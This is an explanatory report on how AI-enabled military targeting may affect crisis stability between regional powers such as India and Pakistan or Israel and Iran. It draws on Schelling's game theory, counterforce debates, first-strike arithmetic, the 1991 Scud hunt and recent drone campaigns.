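# AI-enabled targeting and crisis stability between regional powers

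## What crisis stability means and where AI enters targeting

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) to find, identify, rank or assign military targets, with or without human approval of each one. Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side, even in an acute crisis, has reason to attack first for fear of being attacked. AI-enabled targeting could affect crisis stability by exposing weapons that survive only because an enemy cannot find them. A mobile launcher, a truck that carries, raises and fires a missile, is fairly safe while hidden. If software can find it quickly enough for a strike to arrive before it moves, its owner has a reason to fire early and the enemy has a reason to strike it early. India and Pakistan fought with missiles and drones in May 2025, and Israel and Iran did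 so a month later. Strategists disagree about whether AI-enabled targeting gives such rivals more reason to strike first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The theory comes from the Cold War. In the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition) introduces the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and either suspicion is a reason to shoot first.

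Two states, A and B, can face each other in the same way. Schelling gave the four possible outcomes these values:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| A attacks | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | both get 0 |

Each state values peace more than a successful surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack an opponent it trusts to wait. Suppose, however, that B may attack anyway, with probability p, because its leaders are irrational, because A has misread what they want, or because somebody launches by mistake. A's expected payoff is 1 − 1.5p if it waits and 0.5 − 0.5p if it attacks. The two are equal when p is 0.5. Above that, A does better by attacking, even though it would still prefer peace.

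Schelling's general rule is that a state should wait as long as p, the chance it assigns to the other side attacking, stays below 1 − h, where h is what a successful surprise gains the attacker and costs the victim. The first-strike advantage, the difference between how a side fares if it strikes first and if it is struck first, is 2h in this table. Better targeting raises h, which makes a crisis more dangerous even if neither side's intentions change. If h rises from 0.5 to 0.8, A should attack once it puts the chance of B attacking above one in five, rather than one in two.

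Schelling expected layers of suspicion ("he thinks we think he'll attack") to multiply the danger, but found that between calculating opponents they do not. If both states know the basic probabilities, either one already has enough reason to attack, in which case both do, or neither has, and the extra suspicion adds nothing. The danger does spiral if fear itself makes people more likely to shoot, and it can also spiral through a faulty warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and for a given budget, settings that reduce one error increase the other. A frightened state will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against nothing. Its opponent sees the greater danger and adjusts its own system in the same direction. An AI detector has the same trade-off, since lowering its threshold for reporting a launcher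 makes it miss fewer launchers but flag more ordinary lorries.

The ability to achieve surprise can leave a state worse off, which matters for any state buying faster targeting. With p at 0.6, A expects 0.1 from waiting and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks, and B foresees this and attacks too. If A had no means of achieving surprise, it would expect 0 from attacking and would wait. B would know that, and both would be better off. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should be willing to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

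### Deterrence, arms races and the two balances

Writers use "stability" loosely. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, proposes a narrow meaning, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. The definition at the head of this section is wider because regional rivals can also strike first with conventional missiles. Acton does count conventional weapons where they could destroy nuclear forces. He also separates crisis stability from first-strike stability, which depends only on technical matters such as missile accuracy and silo strength. First-strike stability is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, since leaders under pressure also misjudge, panic and take bad advice. Acton thinks a state that fears a disarming attack is much more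 likely to launch a limited strike, meant to frighten the opponent into backing down, than an all-out one.

Deterrence is a broader idea. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* defines it as using threats to keep another actor from doing something, either by denial (the attack would fail) or by punishment (retaliation would outweigh the gain). Deterrence can fail even when neither side fears a surprise attack. A government may want something, judge the likely punishment bearable, and attack. Acton replies to sceptics who complain that stability theory reduces war to misunderstanding that Schelling never claimed this. Political conflict brings states to the brink of war, and crisis instability is one of several ways they may then start fighting. Attributing a war between regional powers to crisis instability therefore requires evidence that one side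 struck because it feared being struck.

Arms-race stability means that states have no reason to build up their forces out of that same fear. Acton treats it and crisis stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. Within minutes or days, a state that fears for its weapons can use them. Within hours or days, it can also raise its alert level and disperse its launchers from their garages, which protects them but may look like preparation for an attack. Over months it can move existing weapons, and over years it can build more. Dispersal is especially dangerous if it comes with pre-delegation, authority given in advance for units to fire if they lose contact with their commanders. Better targeting on one side might therefore leave the other with a larger arsenal and looser launch orders, even if it never provokes a first strike.

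The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier at a given level of spending. The usual argument is that where attack is easier, states arm faster and have more reason to strike first. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answer critics who said the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They express the balance as a ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. This definition fits missile and drone wars imperfectly, because the attacker usually wants to destroy launchers, radars or factories rather than hold ground. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst somewhere in the middle, so their welfare falls and then partly recovers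 as attack gets easier. Crisis stability depends on whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, and cheap drones could change the cost of attack considerably without changing that.

The stability-instability paradox holds that when two states are sure neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) traces the idea to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who in 1965 wrote that strategists already made the point often. The Stimson Center uses it to help explain why India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, keep fighting. Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argues nearly the reverse. If nuclear stability made limited war safe, Kapur reasoned, Pakistan, the weaker side, should have been cautious and India should have hit back hard. Instead he saw Pakistani boldness and Indian restraint,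 and he attributed both to the danger that a conventional war would turn nuclear. That danger deterred a full Indian response, which let Pakistan mount limited attacks. Indian restraint has weakened since he wrote, with strikes in 2016, 2019 and, on a much larger scale, 2025, which fits the paradox better than his account. But his point that a state may find some instability useful still holds. Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026) finds the same tension in Schelling, who argued for stability and at about the same time advised President Kennedy to use nuclear weapons, if at all, to raise the level of risk facing the Soviet Union.

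### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide the targeting cycle in various ways, but the steps are always roughly to find a target, fix its position, track it, select it, strike it and assess the result. AI can do some of the work at every step. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through the cycle, using kinds of software that advanced militaries already have. Airwars is critical of military AI and wrote the scenario to show where errors can enter. It explains the mechanism well but doesn't show how often errors occur.

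Finding starts with more satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals than any staff could review. Image-recognition networks pick out vehicles and other objects, while anomaly detectors flag changes between pictures taken over time. In the Airwars story, a month of scanning turns up twelve sites of unusual activity, including a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going. People decide which alerts deserve a closer look. The typical mistake is to take ordinary variation, such as a delivery or a new market day, for a threat.

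Software combines signals from different sources to fix and track a target. The army in the story monitors every phone that enters the area around the community centre. One of those phones sends a text, a language model translates it, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst can see the original message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. A human is still in charge at this point but has no way to check the translation.

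Identification and ranking come next. The software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores from 1 to 10 how likely he is to belong to the opposing army, based on his calls, his social media contacts and his movements past hacked street cameras. He scores seven, which is the cut-off. The rules require a person to review the evidence, but the analyst has only three minutes because of the emergency, so she skips part of the file and confirms the score. Psychologists call this habit of deferring to a machine's output automation bias. When the target is a missile force, the reviewer has to decide whether a shape under a net is a launcher, a decoy or a lorry, under much the same pressure.

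A commander then selects targets and weapons, often with a decision-support system, which is software that combines intelligence and recommends targets or weapons. Such a system can compare the list of targets with the aircraft, missiles and drones within range, estimate the damage to nearby buildings and propose which to use against each target. People still choose what is worth hitting and answer for that choice. They also judge whether a particular base is too close to an enemy's nuclear command to strike, provided that someone with the authority to make that political judgement sees the list in time.

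During a strike, image recognition on a drone can confirm that the target is still there. In the story, it labels four figures loading crates as men of military age, based on their size and gait. A pilot or operator usually releases the weapon, but some loitering munitions, drones that circle while searching for a target and destroy themselves in hitting it, home in on radar signals with no further order. Afterwards, software compares pictures from before and after the strike, and analysts judge whether a hole in a roof means that the launcher inside is destroyed. This step matters in a crisis because a commander who wrongly believes that most of the enemy's launchers are gone will take risks he would otherwise avoid.

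Using AI throughout the targeting chain saves time, which matters against a mobile launcher because the strike has to land before the launcher moves. The introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that plentiful sensors, AI processing and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear missiles at risk. An attacker might also hope that a victim of non-nuclear strikes would hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons. The introduction lists stabilizing effects too. AI could help staffs separate real signals from noise, and better surveillance could give leaders longer to decide. *Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes the pressure on the threatened side to use its weapons or lose them, but adds that nobody can yet put reliable figures on the risk. Much depends on how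 many launchers a strike would miss.

### Which states count as regional powers

In this report, a regional power is a state that can fight its neighbours with modern forces but lacks the global reach of the United States, China or Russia. The main cases are India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, and Israel and Iran. Most analysts believe Israel has nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies this, and there is no public evidence that Iran has built one.

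Whether India counts as a regional power is open to dispute. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sorts the states in its Asia Power Index into superpowers, major powers, middle powers and minor powers. Patton and Sato's *India reaches major power status* reported that India passed the 40-point threshold for a major power in 2025, while its gap with China widened. That gap has since shrunk to its smallest since the index began in 2018, according to IANS's *India consolidates major power status in Asia, narrows gap with China* (2026). Even so, China scored 73.6 and the United States 78.9 in the 2026 edition, both above the 70 points a superpower needs, as the Free Press Journal's *Asia Power Index 2026* (2026) notes. Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, expects India to become a great power without gaining influence to match. An opinion article in ThePrint, *A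 new Indian foreign policy consensus is emerging*, argues that Indian strategists increasingly accept that the country is not yet a great power. This report includes India mainly because of whom it fights and at what range. India's planning against Pakistan also has to allow for China, as Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) argues from the Pakistani side.

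The most obvious difference between regional rivals and the great powers is distance. Missiles can cross between India and Pakistan in minutes, and some can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the side under attack may have to guess which is coming. Israel and Iran are roughly a thousand kilometres apart at their closest, which gives them somewhat longer. Doctrine can make the guess harder. India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan intends its arsenal to deter threats at every level of fighting. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* describes this mismatch as a strain on crisis stability.

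Regional powers also have fewer bases and smaller arsenals. Kapur noted in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that neither country had the large and varied forces of the superpowers. A short list of targets is easier for an opponent to monitor and strike. A small arsenal may also affect how a state uses AI. Horowitz (2026) judges from early evidence that the less a nuclear state trusts its second strike (its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack), the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If he is right, the states that trust their second strike least have the strongest motive to automate, even though they have the least room for error.

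Many regional powers also depend on others for satellite images. India and Israel have only a few reconnaissance satellites of their own, and most states of this size buy images from commercial firms or get them from an ally. These images can make a weaker state better at finding targets than its budget suggests. But the supplier may delay the images or stop sending them in the middle of a crisis, and the opponent cannot be sure how much the state can see.

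Outsiders also matter at the end of a crisis. The United States helped defuse the India-Pakistan confrontations of 1999, 2001–2002 and 2008, to a lesser extent that of 2019 and, according to US officials, that of 2025. Kapur thought such outside pressure might check escalation, a restraint the superpowers lacked. The Stimson Center argues that it may also lead governments to take larger risks because they expect to be rescued. Mediation also takes hours or days, much longer than the minutes a missile takes to arrive from across the border.

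## Before 2019: hunting mobile missiles and the arithmetic of striking first

### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-documented attempt to find mobile launchers from the air took place in 1991, long before machine learning could help. On 18 January, a day after a US-led coalition opened its air campaign to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel. Scuds were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, which Iraqi engineers had modified to fly further. By one estimate in Rosenau's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), a RAND study, half would miss by more than two kilometres, and each carried a payload of only about 180 kilograms. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the US air forces in the war, called the Scud "a lousy weapon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*.

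Politicians in Washington took the Scud threat more seriously. Saddam Hussein hoped to provoke Israel into retaliating, which might have driven Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Syria out of the coalition. So the coalition diverted a large force to the launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) counts 2,493 sorties against Scud targets of all kinds, about 1,500 of which ended in strikes. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers and special forces claimed another 20 or so, although US planners had believed before the war that Iraq owned 36.

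Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen, who summarised the US Air Force's study of the 1991 Gulf War in 1993, could not confirm a single claim that aircraft had destroyed a mobile launcher. According to their account, reproduced in Frontline's *SS-1 Scud*, most and perhaps all of what pilots hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles with a similar heat and radar signature. UN inspectors later found 19 launchers in Iraq by one count and ten by another, along with 62 complete missiles.

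US intelligence knew the fixed launch sites well but did not know how many mobile launchers there were or where they hid. The fixed sites that aircraft bombed on the first night were decoys. Soviet crews needed up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud. Iraqi crews, who had gained experience firing at Iranian cities in the 1980s, had cut this to under half an hour without the coalition knowing. They avoided sending radio signals before launch, sheltered in culverts and under motorway bridges, and fired mostly at night. They could also work without orders, so destroying Iraq's command network did not stop them.

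The coalition had one good clue to a launcher's position, because each launch lit up the desert for miles. Strike aircraft already in the air saw 42 launches, but their crews located the target well enough to drop a weapon in only eight cases. Speed was only part of the problem, since crews could be overhead within minutes and still be unable to tell a launcher from a lorry. British special forces on the ground could tell them apart, but bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive after the troops found a target, so they began attacking vehicles themselves with shoulder-fired missiles.

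Defenders of the hunt said it suppressed the launchers even if it didn't destroy them. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day). Pressure from the air probably accounts for some of the fall, and US military intelligence thought the pressure also made it harder for Iraq to fire several missiles at once and swamp the defences. But launches increased again in the last week. On 25 February, after more than five weeks of hunting, a Scud killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia (U.S. Department of Defense, 1996). Rosenau also points out that after the first week Iraq fired at about the same rate from the west, where special forces were searching, as from the south, where they were not.

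The hunt helped keep Israel out of the war, which was its purpose, but it failed to destroy launchers. Hunts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq also achieved little. CEPA (2026) judges that Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to succeed at scale, and that the 2026 war apparently repeated that success. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats the missiles and the hunt as two systems that evolve together. The Iraqi crews are an example, since they had shortened their launch drill to limit what an enemy might see.

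### How delay enlarges the search

The area that must be searched for a mobile launcher grows with the square of the time since it fired. If a sensor sees the launch and the launcher then drives off at speed v, after time t it can be anywhere inside a circle of radius vt and area π(vt)². At 40 km/h, the radius after 30 minutes is 20 kilometres and the area about 1,257 square kilometres. After five minutes, the radius is 3.3 kilometres and the area about 35 square kilometres, so cutting the delay by a factor of six shrinks the area by a factor of 36. The Pentagon did a similar calculation after the Gulf War and found that a launcher that could be five miles away in ten minutes left aircraft with 78 square miles to search.

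Starting the search sooner may help more by reducing false alarms than by reducing flying time. Suppose the area holds one lorry-sized vehicle per square kilometre, and an image-recognition program mistakes one in 20 for a launcher. A search that begins after 30 minutes produces about 63 false targets, while one that begins after five minutes produces about two, which an aircrew or a few drones could check.

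The calculation makes the generous assumptions that the launcher can drive in any direction at a constant speed, that the searcher knows exactly where and when it started, and that nobody watches it between then and the search. Heavy launchers usually keep to roads or hard ground. If there is only one road, the searcher must cover a 40-kilometre stretch after half an hour and a 6.7-kilometre stretch after five minutes, so cutting the time to a sixth cuts the length of road to search only to a sixth. Mountains and rivers also narrow the search. In open gravel desert, like much of western Iraq, the search area is closer to the full circle.

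Cover makes a fast search less effective. A crew with a hiding place three kilometres from its launch point can reach it in four and a half minutes at 40 km/h, so a search that starts after five minutes is too late to catch the launcher on the move. The searcher then has to inspect every bridge, shed and tunnel within the circle the launcher could have reached. Speed still helps, since a smaller circle contains fewer hiding places, but it no longer guarantees that the launcher is in view.

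Software can shorten only part of the delay between imaging a launcher and striking it. If analysts take 25 minutes to recognise the launcher and assign an aircraft that is 75 kilometres away and flies at 900 km/h, instant analysis would still leave a five-minute flight. The launcher must also be in a sensor's view at the right moment, and a satellite that passes once a day will usually miss it. A drone that stays overhead and follows the launcher removes the uncertainty about its position, provided the enemy cannot shoot the drone down.

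### The claim that hiding no longer works

Political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that improvements of this kind had already changed nuclear strategy. Nuclear states protect their weapons mainly by hardening, which means burying or armouring them, and by concealment. In their view, more accurate weapons undercut hardening and better remote sensing undercuts concealment, so it was becoming practical again to destroy an enemy's missiles, launchers or nuclear forces before they are used, which is known as counterforce.

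A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a hardened target as 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target and C is the distance from the aim point within which half the warheads land. If R and C are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If better guidance halves C, it rises to 94 per cent. Raising it that much with a larger explosion instead would take about eight times the yield, because R grows with the cube root of yield. Concrete thick enough to protect a target from one generation of missiles may therefore give little protection against a more accurate generation.

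The argument that missiles have become harder to hide depends more on circumstances. Satellites, drones and radar can watch for longer and in finer detail than in 1991, but whether they find a given launcher depends on cover, decoys and the crew's habits. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they had predicted that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts believed.

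Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that US missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This is a serious gap in a claim about nuclear forces in general, but it matters less for regional powers, which have few submarines or none and keep most of their missiles on lorries. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes another group, the optimists, who believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because an attacker cannot rule out retaliation. Their argument assumes that the attacker's leaders are cautious, whereas Lieber and Press's requires only that some leaders, in some crisis, believe a strike would work.

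### India's interest in disarming Pakistan

Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang applied the argument to India and Pakistan in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019). They contend that India was developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear missiles, perhaps before they were launched. Most outsiders had assumed that India, which has a no-first-use policy, would use its nuclear weapons only to retaliate against Pakistani cities.

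They trace the motive to a problem that India had not solved with conventional forces. Pakistan fields a short-range nuclear missile, the Nasr, for use against Indian troops who cross the border. If Pakistan fired one, India could destroy Pakistani cities, but few people believe it would do so over a battlefield attack. India could instead respond with a battlefield nuclear strike of its own, but Pakistan would still have its longer-range missiles and could use them against Indian cities. Destroying those missiles would avoid both problems. Pakistan had only tens of them, and India had been mapping them for years.

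Some of the evidence that India might strike first comes from its serving and former officials. Shivshankar Menon, India's national security adviser until 2014, wrote in 2016 of a "potential gray area" in which India might strike first if it were certain that an enemy's launch was imminent. He also wrote that Pakistani use of battlefield nuclear weapons would free India to undertake a "comprehensive first strike". B.S. Nagal, a retired general who had commanded India's nuclear forces, argued for abandoning the promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Manohar Parrikar, while defence minister, asked in a personal capacity why he should bind himself to it.

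The rest of the evidence concerns hardware. In 2003, India's best imaging satellite could make out objects about six metres across, which was enough to find a hangar but not a lorry. By 2018, India had at least six satellites with a resolution of a metre or better, and two radar satellites that worked at night and through cloud. Commercial firms had added more, including a fleet of about 150 small satellites that photographed the same places daily. The range of Indian drones had grown from 300 kilometres to 1,000. Clary and Narang describe how one such drone could circle over a suspected storage site with a radar that detects moving vehicles, pick out anything the size of a launcher as it left, and follow it. India would then not have to search an area that grew the longer the launcher had been moving. India also kept some missiles ready to fire within minutes, or even seconds, whereas it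 had once stored warheads and missiles separately.

They nevertheless doubt that a disarming strike would succeed. They describe the gap between India's sensors in 2018 and those of the United States in 1991 as "not enormous", although India had probably spent decades looking for Pakistan's hiding places, which the Americans had not done in Iraq. Decoys are cheap because a launcher is little more than an adapted tractor-trailer. Pakistan has built underground stores that might hold dozens of launchers or none, and India would have to use warheads on all of them. Destroying Pakistan's aircraft would also take many warheads. Hitting 11 main air bases with two warheads each, and 24 other long runways and 43 shorter ones that some of the jets could use with one each, would take 89 of the 130 to 140 warheads India was thought to have.

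Clary and Narang think India would need nuclear weapons to destroy mobile launchers, partly because a large explosion makes up for not knowing exactly where a launcher is. That advantage shrinks quickly as the launcher moves. If one warhead wrecked every vehicle within two kilometres, it would cover about 12.6 square kilometres. Covering the area that one launcher could reach in five minutes would take at least three such warheads, and covering the area it could reach in 30 minutes would take at least 100. Vijay Shankar, another former commander of India's nuclear forces, believes that accurate conventional weapons would be enough. Those weapons would need much better information about where the launchers are.

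Indian and foreign analysts have disputed the whole argument. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, called many of the responses to Narang dismissive. Analysts variously doubted that India was changing its strategy, that it had the means, or that a change would make matters worse. *India and Counterforce* (2020), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the evidence unconvincing because it consists mostly of remarks by retired officials and separate pieces of technology. That is a reasonable objection to any confident claim about Indian plans. Clary and Narang themselves consider two innocent explanations, that scientists built accurate missiles without much political direction and that officials were bluffing to make Pakistan overspend, but find both unlikely.

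However, crisis stability depends less on India's real intention than on what Pakistan believes it to be. In January 2017, Pakistan tested a missile meant to carry several warheads, saying it needed to defeat Indian missile defences. Such a missile is also a better target, since one hit destroys several warheads. Pakistan was also putting nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. Few of these submarines would be at sea in peacetime, so India would have a reason to attack the rest in port early in a war. Clary and Narang warn that fear of an Indian first strike could take hold before India was able to carry one out.

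### When striking first pays

A calculation makes this fear more precise. Suppose a government expects to lose L1 if it strikes first and L2 if the enemy does, and puts the chance of an enemy attack at p. Waiting means losing L2 if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected loss is p × L2. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than L1/L2. Schelling's rule that a state should wait while p is below 1 − h has the same form, where h is the share of L2 that a first strike would save.

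Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers, each of which does one unit of damage if it survives to fire, and war itself does another 50 units. If the enemy strikes first, all 100 fire and L2 is 150. If the government strikes first and destroys 20 launchers, L1 is 50 + 80 = 130 and the threshold is 130/150, or 0.87, so it should attack only if it is almost sure that the enemy is about to. If its strike would destroy 70, L1 is 80 and the threshold falls to 0.53, so it should attack even if it thinks an enemy attack is only slightly more likely than not.

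A government decides whether to strike based on the share of launchers it believes it can destroy, which may be far from the true share. Take a leader who puts the chance of an attack at 0.6 and whose staff promise to destroy 70 per cent of the launchers. Waiting has an expected loss of 90 and striking a loss of 80, so the leader strikes. If the strike destroys only 20 per cent, the loss is 130. Such mistakes can be large. In the Gulf War, pilots claimed to have destroyed more than twice as many launchers as planners thought Iraq had. A target-finding program that reports every lorry as a launcher would produce the same error with higher reported confidence.

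Better targeting by one state also changes its rival's calculation. Suppose state A has good sensors and B is its weaker rival. B can destroy only ten of A's 100 launchers, so its loss from striking first is 50 + 90 = 140. If A strikes first, B loses 150 plus one unit for each launcher destroyed, because it needs those launchers for its own defence. If A can destroy 20 per cent of them, B's L2 is 170 and its threshold is 0.82. At 70 per cent, its L2 is 220 and its threshold is 0.64. B is now more willing to strike first, although its own weapons have not improved.

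A can work this out, so it must now consider B more dangerous. How much more dangerous depends on how frightened B's leaders already are, which A cannot see. Suppose, for illustration, that A treats every level of fear from 0 to 1 as equally likely. B attacks if its fear exceeds its threshold, so A puts the chance of an attack at 1 minus that threshold.

| Share of B's launchers A can destroy | A's threshold | B's threshold | A's estimate that B will attack |
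|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

As A's targeting improves, the level of fear that would justify an attack falls, while A's actual fear rises. At 90 per cent the two cross, and A attacks. B can do the same calculation, so it expects a certain attack and should fire first. The crossing point depends on invented numbers and on the assumption about B's fear, so it has no value as a forecast. But B's column depends only on what B thinks A can do. When India's defence research agency advertised a missile defence with a 99.8 per cent hit rate, a figure that Clary and Narang say "strains mathematical credulity", a Pakistani planner who half believed it had reason to worry that Pakistan would be left with no way to retaliate.

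### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

Few wars have begun because one side feared an imminent attack, which suggests that governments do not usually decide by the arithmetic of striking first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, Reiter (1995) examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

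*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, estimating that 29 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how the wars are classified. The two counts do not really conflict, because this one includes preventive wars. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, even if it does not fear an imminent attack. The usual modern example is bombing a rival's unfinished nuclear programme. Crisis stability concerns only pre-emption, so Reiter's count is the relevant one, although a state that can find launchers easily may also find preventive war more attractive.

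The formula is consistent with Reiter's result if the cost of war is high. If that cost rises from 50 units to 500 and the number of launchers stays at 100, a strike that destroys 70 per cent of them has a threshold of 530/600, or 0.88, a level of certainty that few leaders ever reach. *Preemptive War*, from the teaching site Game Theory 101, also argues that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the costs of war.

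Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, goes further and denies that pre-emptive motives, as writers usually describe them, explain war at all. Since fighting destroys things that both sides value, there is normally some settlement both would prefer, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and war would cost each of them 20. Each would accept any share above 30, so any split between 30 and 70 could satisfy both. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each holds out for at least 40 and the range is half as wide. At 70 per cent only an even split is left, and beyond that no division satisfies both. A smaller advantage does not cause a war by itself, but it leaves less room for a deal, so a misjudgement that might have been harmless is more likely to lead to fighting.

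Reiter's count is limited as evidence about the present because it ends in 1980, when nobody could reliably find a hidden missile launcher, and because states have sometimes avoided pre-emptive wars by protecting their forces in time. His 1967 case, the only one between regional rivals, is the one where a first strike worked best. Egypt's aircraft stood in the open at known bases, and Israel destroyed most of them in a morning. Historians still argue over to what extent Israeli leaders expected an Egyptian attack, but those leaders had good reason to trust their estimate of what a strike would achieve.

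The formula also omits things that have stopped governments from striking, such as the political consequences of firing first. In October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, rejected a proposed pre-emptive air strike because she feared that Israel would get no American help if it appeared to have started the war. With p close to 1, the formula would have favored the strike. Allies can restrain a state even after missiles have begun to land, as the United States restrained Israel in 1991. They can also make a first strike more likely, if a government counts on them to intercept the missiles that survive it.

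The formula's largest omission is nuclear retaliation. It counts one unit of loss for each surviving launcher, so destroying 90 per cent looks much better than destroying 70. If the launchers carry nuclear weapons, a leader may regard the loss of one city as unbearable and see little difference between five surviving missiles and 15. Clary and Narang take 90 per cent as an optimistic case for India and reckon that it would leave Pakistan with about five strategic missiles, which would normally deter any reasonable Indian leader. That implies a force of about 50. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 missiles, and the chances are independent, it has about one chance in 200 of destroying them all. To have an even chance, it would need a 98.6 per cent chance of destroying each one. No hunt for mobile launchers had come close to that figure by 2019, but Pakistan's planners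 could not be sure that India's leaders would make this calculation.

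## 2019 to 2021: cheap drones reach regional armed forces

The United States and Israel were once almost the only states with armed drones, and few others could hit a chosen building from hundreds of kilometres away. Lieber and Press were thinking mainly of American weapons when they argued in 2017 that targets had become harder to hide. Within four years, regional powers were making precise strikes with drones that cost a few million dollars or less.

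### Abqaiq, September 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. The open-source analysis site T-Intelligence reports the Saudi defence ministry's count of 18 drones that struck Abqaiq, four cruise missiles that struck Khurais, and three more missiles that crashed in the desert on the way to Abqaiq. The attack disrupted half of Saudi oil production, or about 5 per cent of world supply, according to *Houthis Strike Saudi Oil Infrastructure*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

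The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement at war with Saudi Arabia in Yemen, said they had attacked the two Saudi oil facilities with ten drones. Four days later a Saudi military spokesman said that the attack had come from the north and that Iran had sponsored it (Binnie, *Saudi military presents evidence of Iranian involvement in oil facility attacks*). The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020) also thought the Houthis unlikely to be responsible, because the weapons probably could not fly that far from Houthi territory and had approached both sites from northerly directions (RNZ, 2020). In June 2020 the UN Secretary-General reported that the weapons came from Iran (Al-Monitor, 2020), though this did not settle who had launched them. Iran replied that the UN lacked the expertise for such an investigation (Gulf Business).

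Saudi Arabia blamed Iran within days but, whatever its reasons, did not strike back. A government that cannot prove who attacked it will find it harder to win allies' support for retaliation, which weakens deterrence by punishment.

The attack required little reconnaissance because an oil plant does not move and anyone can find its coordinates in commercial satellite pictures. The attack is therefore poor evidence about hunting mobile launchers. But runways, large radars and command posts are also fixed, and a state that opens a war by destroying them with cheap weapons gains much of the advantage of striking first without having to find any launchers.

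### Turkey's campaigns in Libya and Syria

Turkey's main weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that carries small laser-guided bombs. It costs about $5 million, according to the Canadian Naval Review's *International Drone SITREP*. The TB2 is a medium-altitude long-endurance (MALE) drone, a type that can circle for many hours and return to base for reuse.

In Libya, the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, backed by Turkey, was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar, backed by the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Egypt. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the campaign from press, think-tank and open-source reports. Turkey supplied 12 TB2 drones between May and July 2019. Haftar's forces had the Pantsir, a Russian short-range air-defence system, and within a few months they had destroyed nearly all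 the drones, some of them on the runway.

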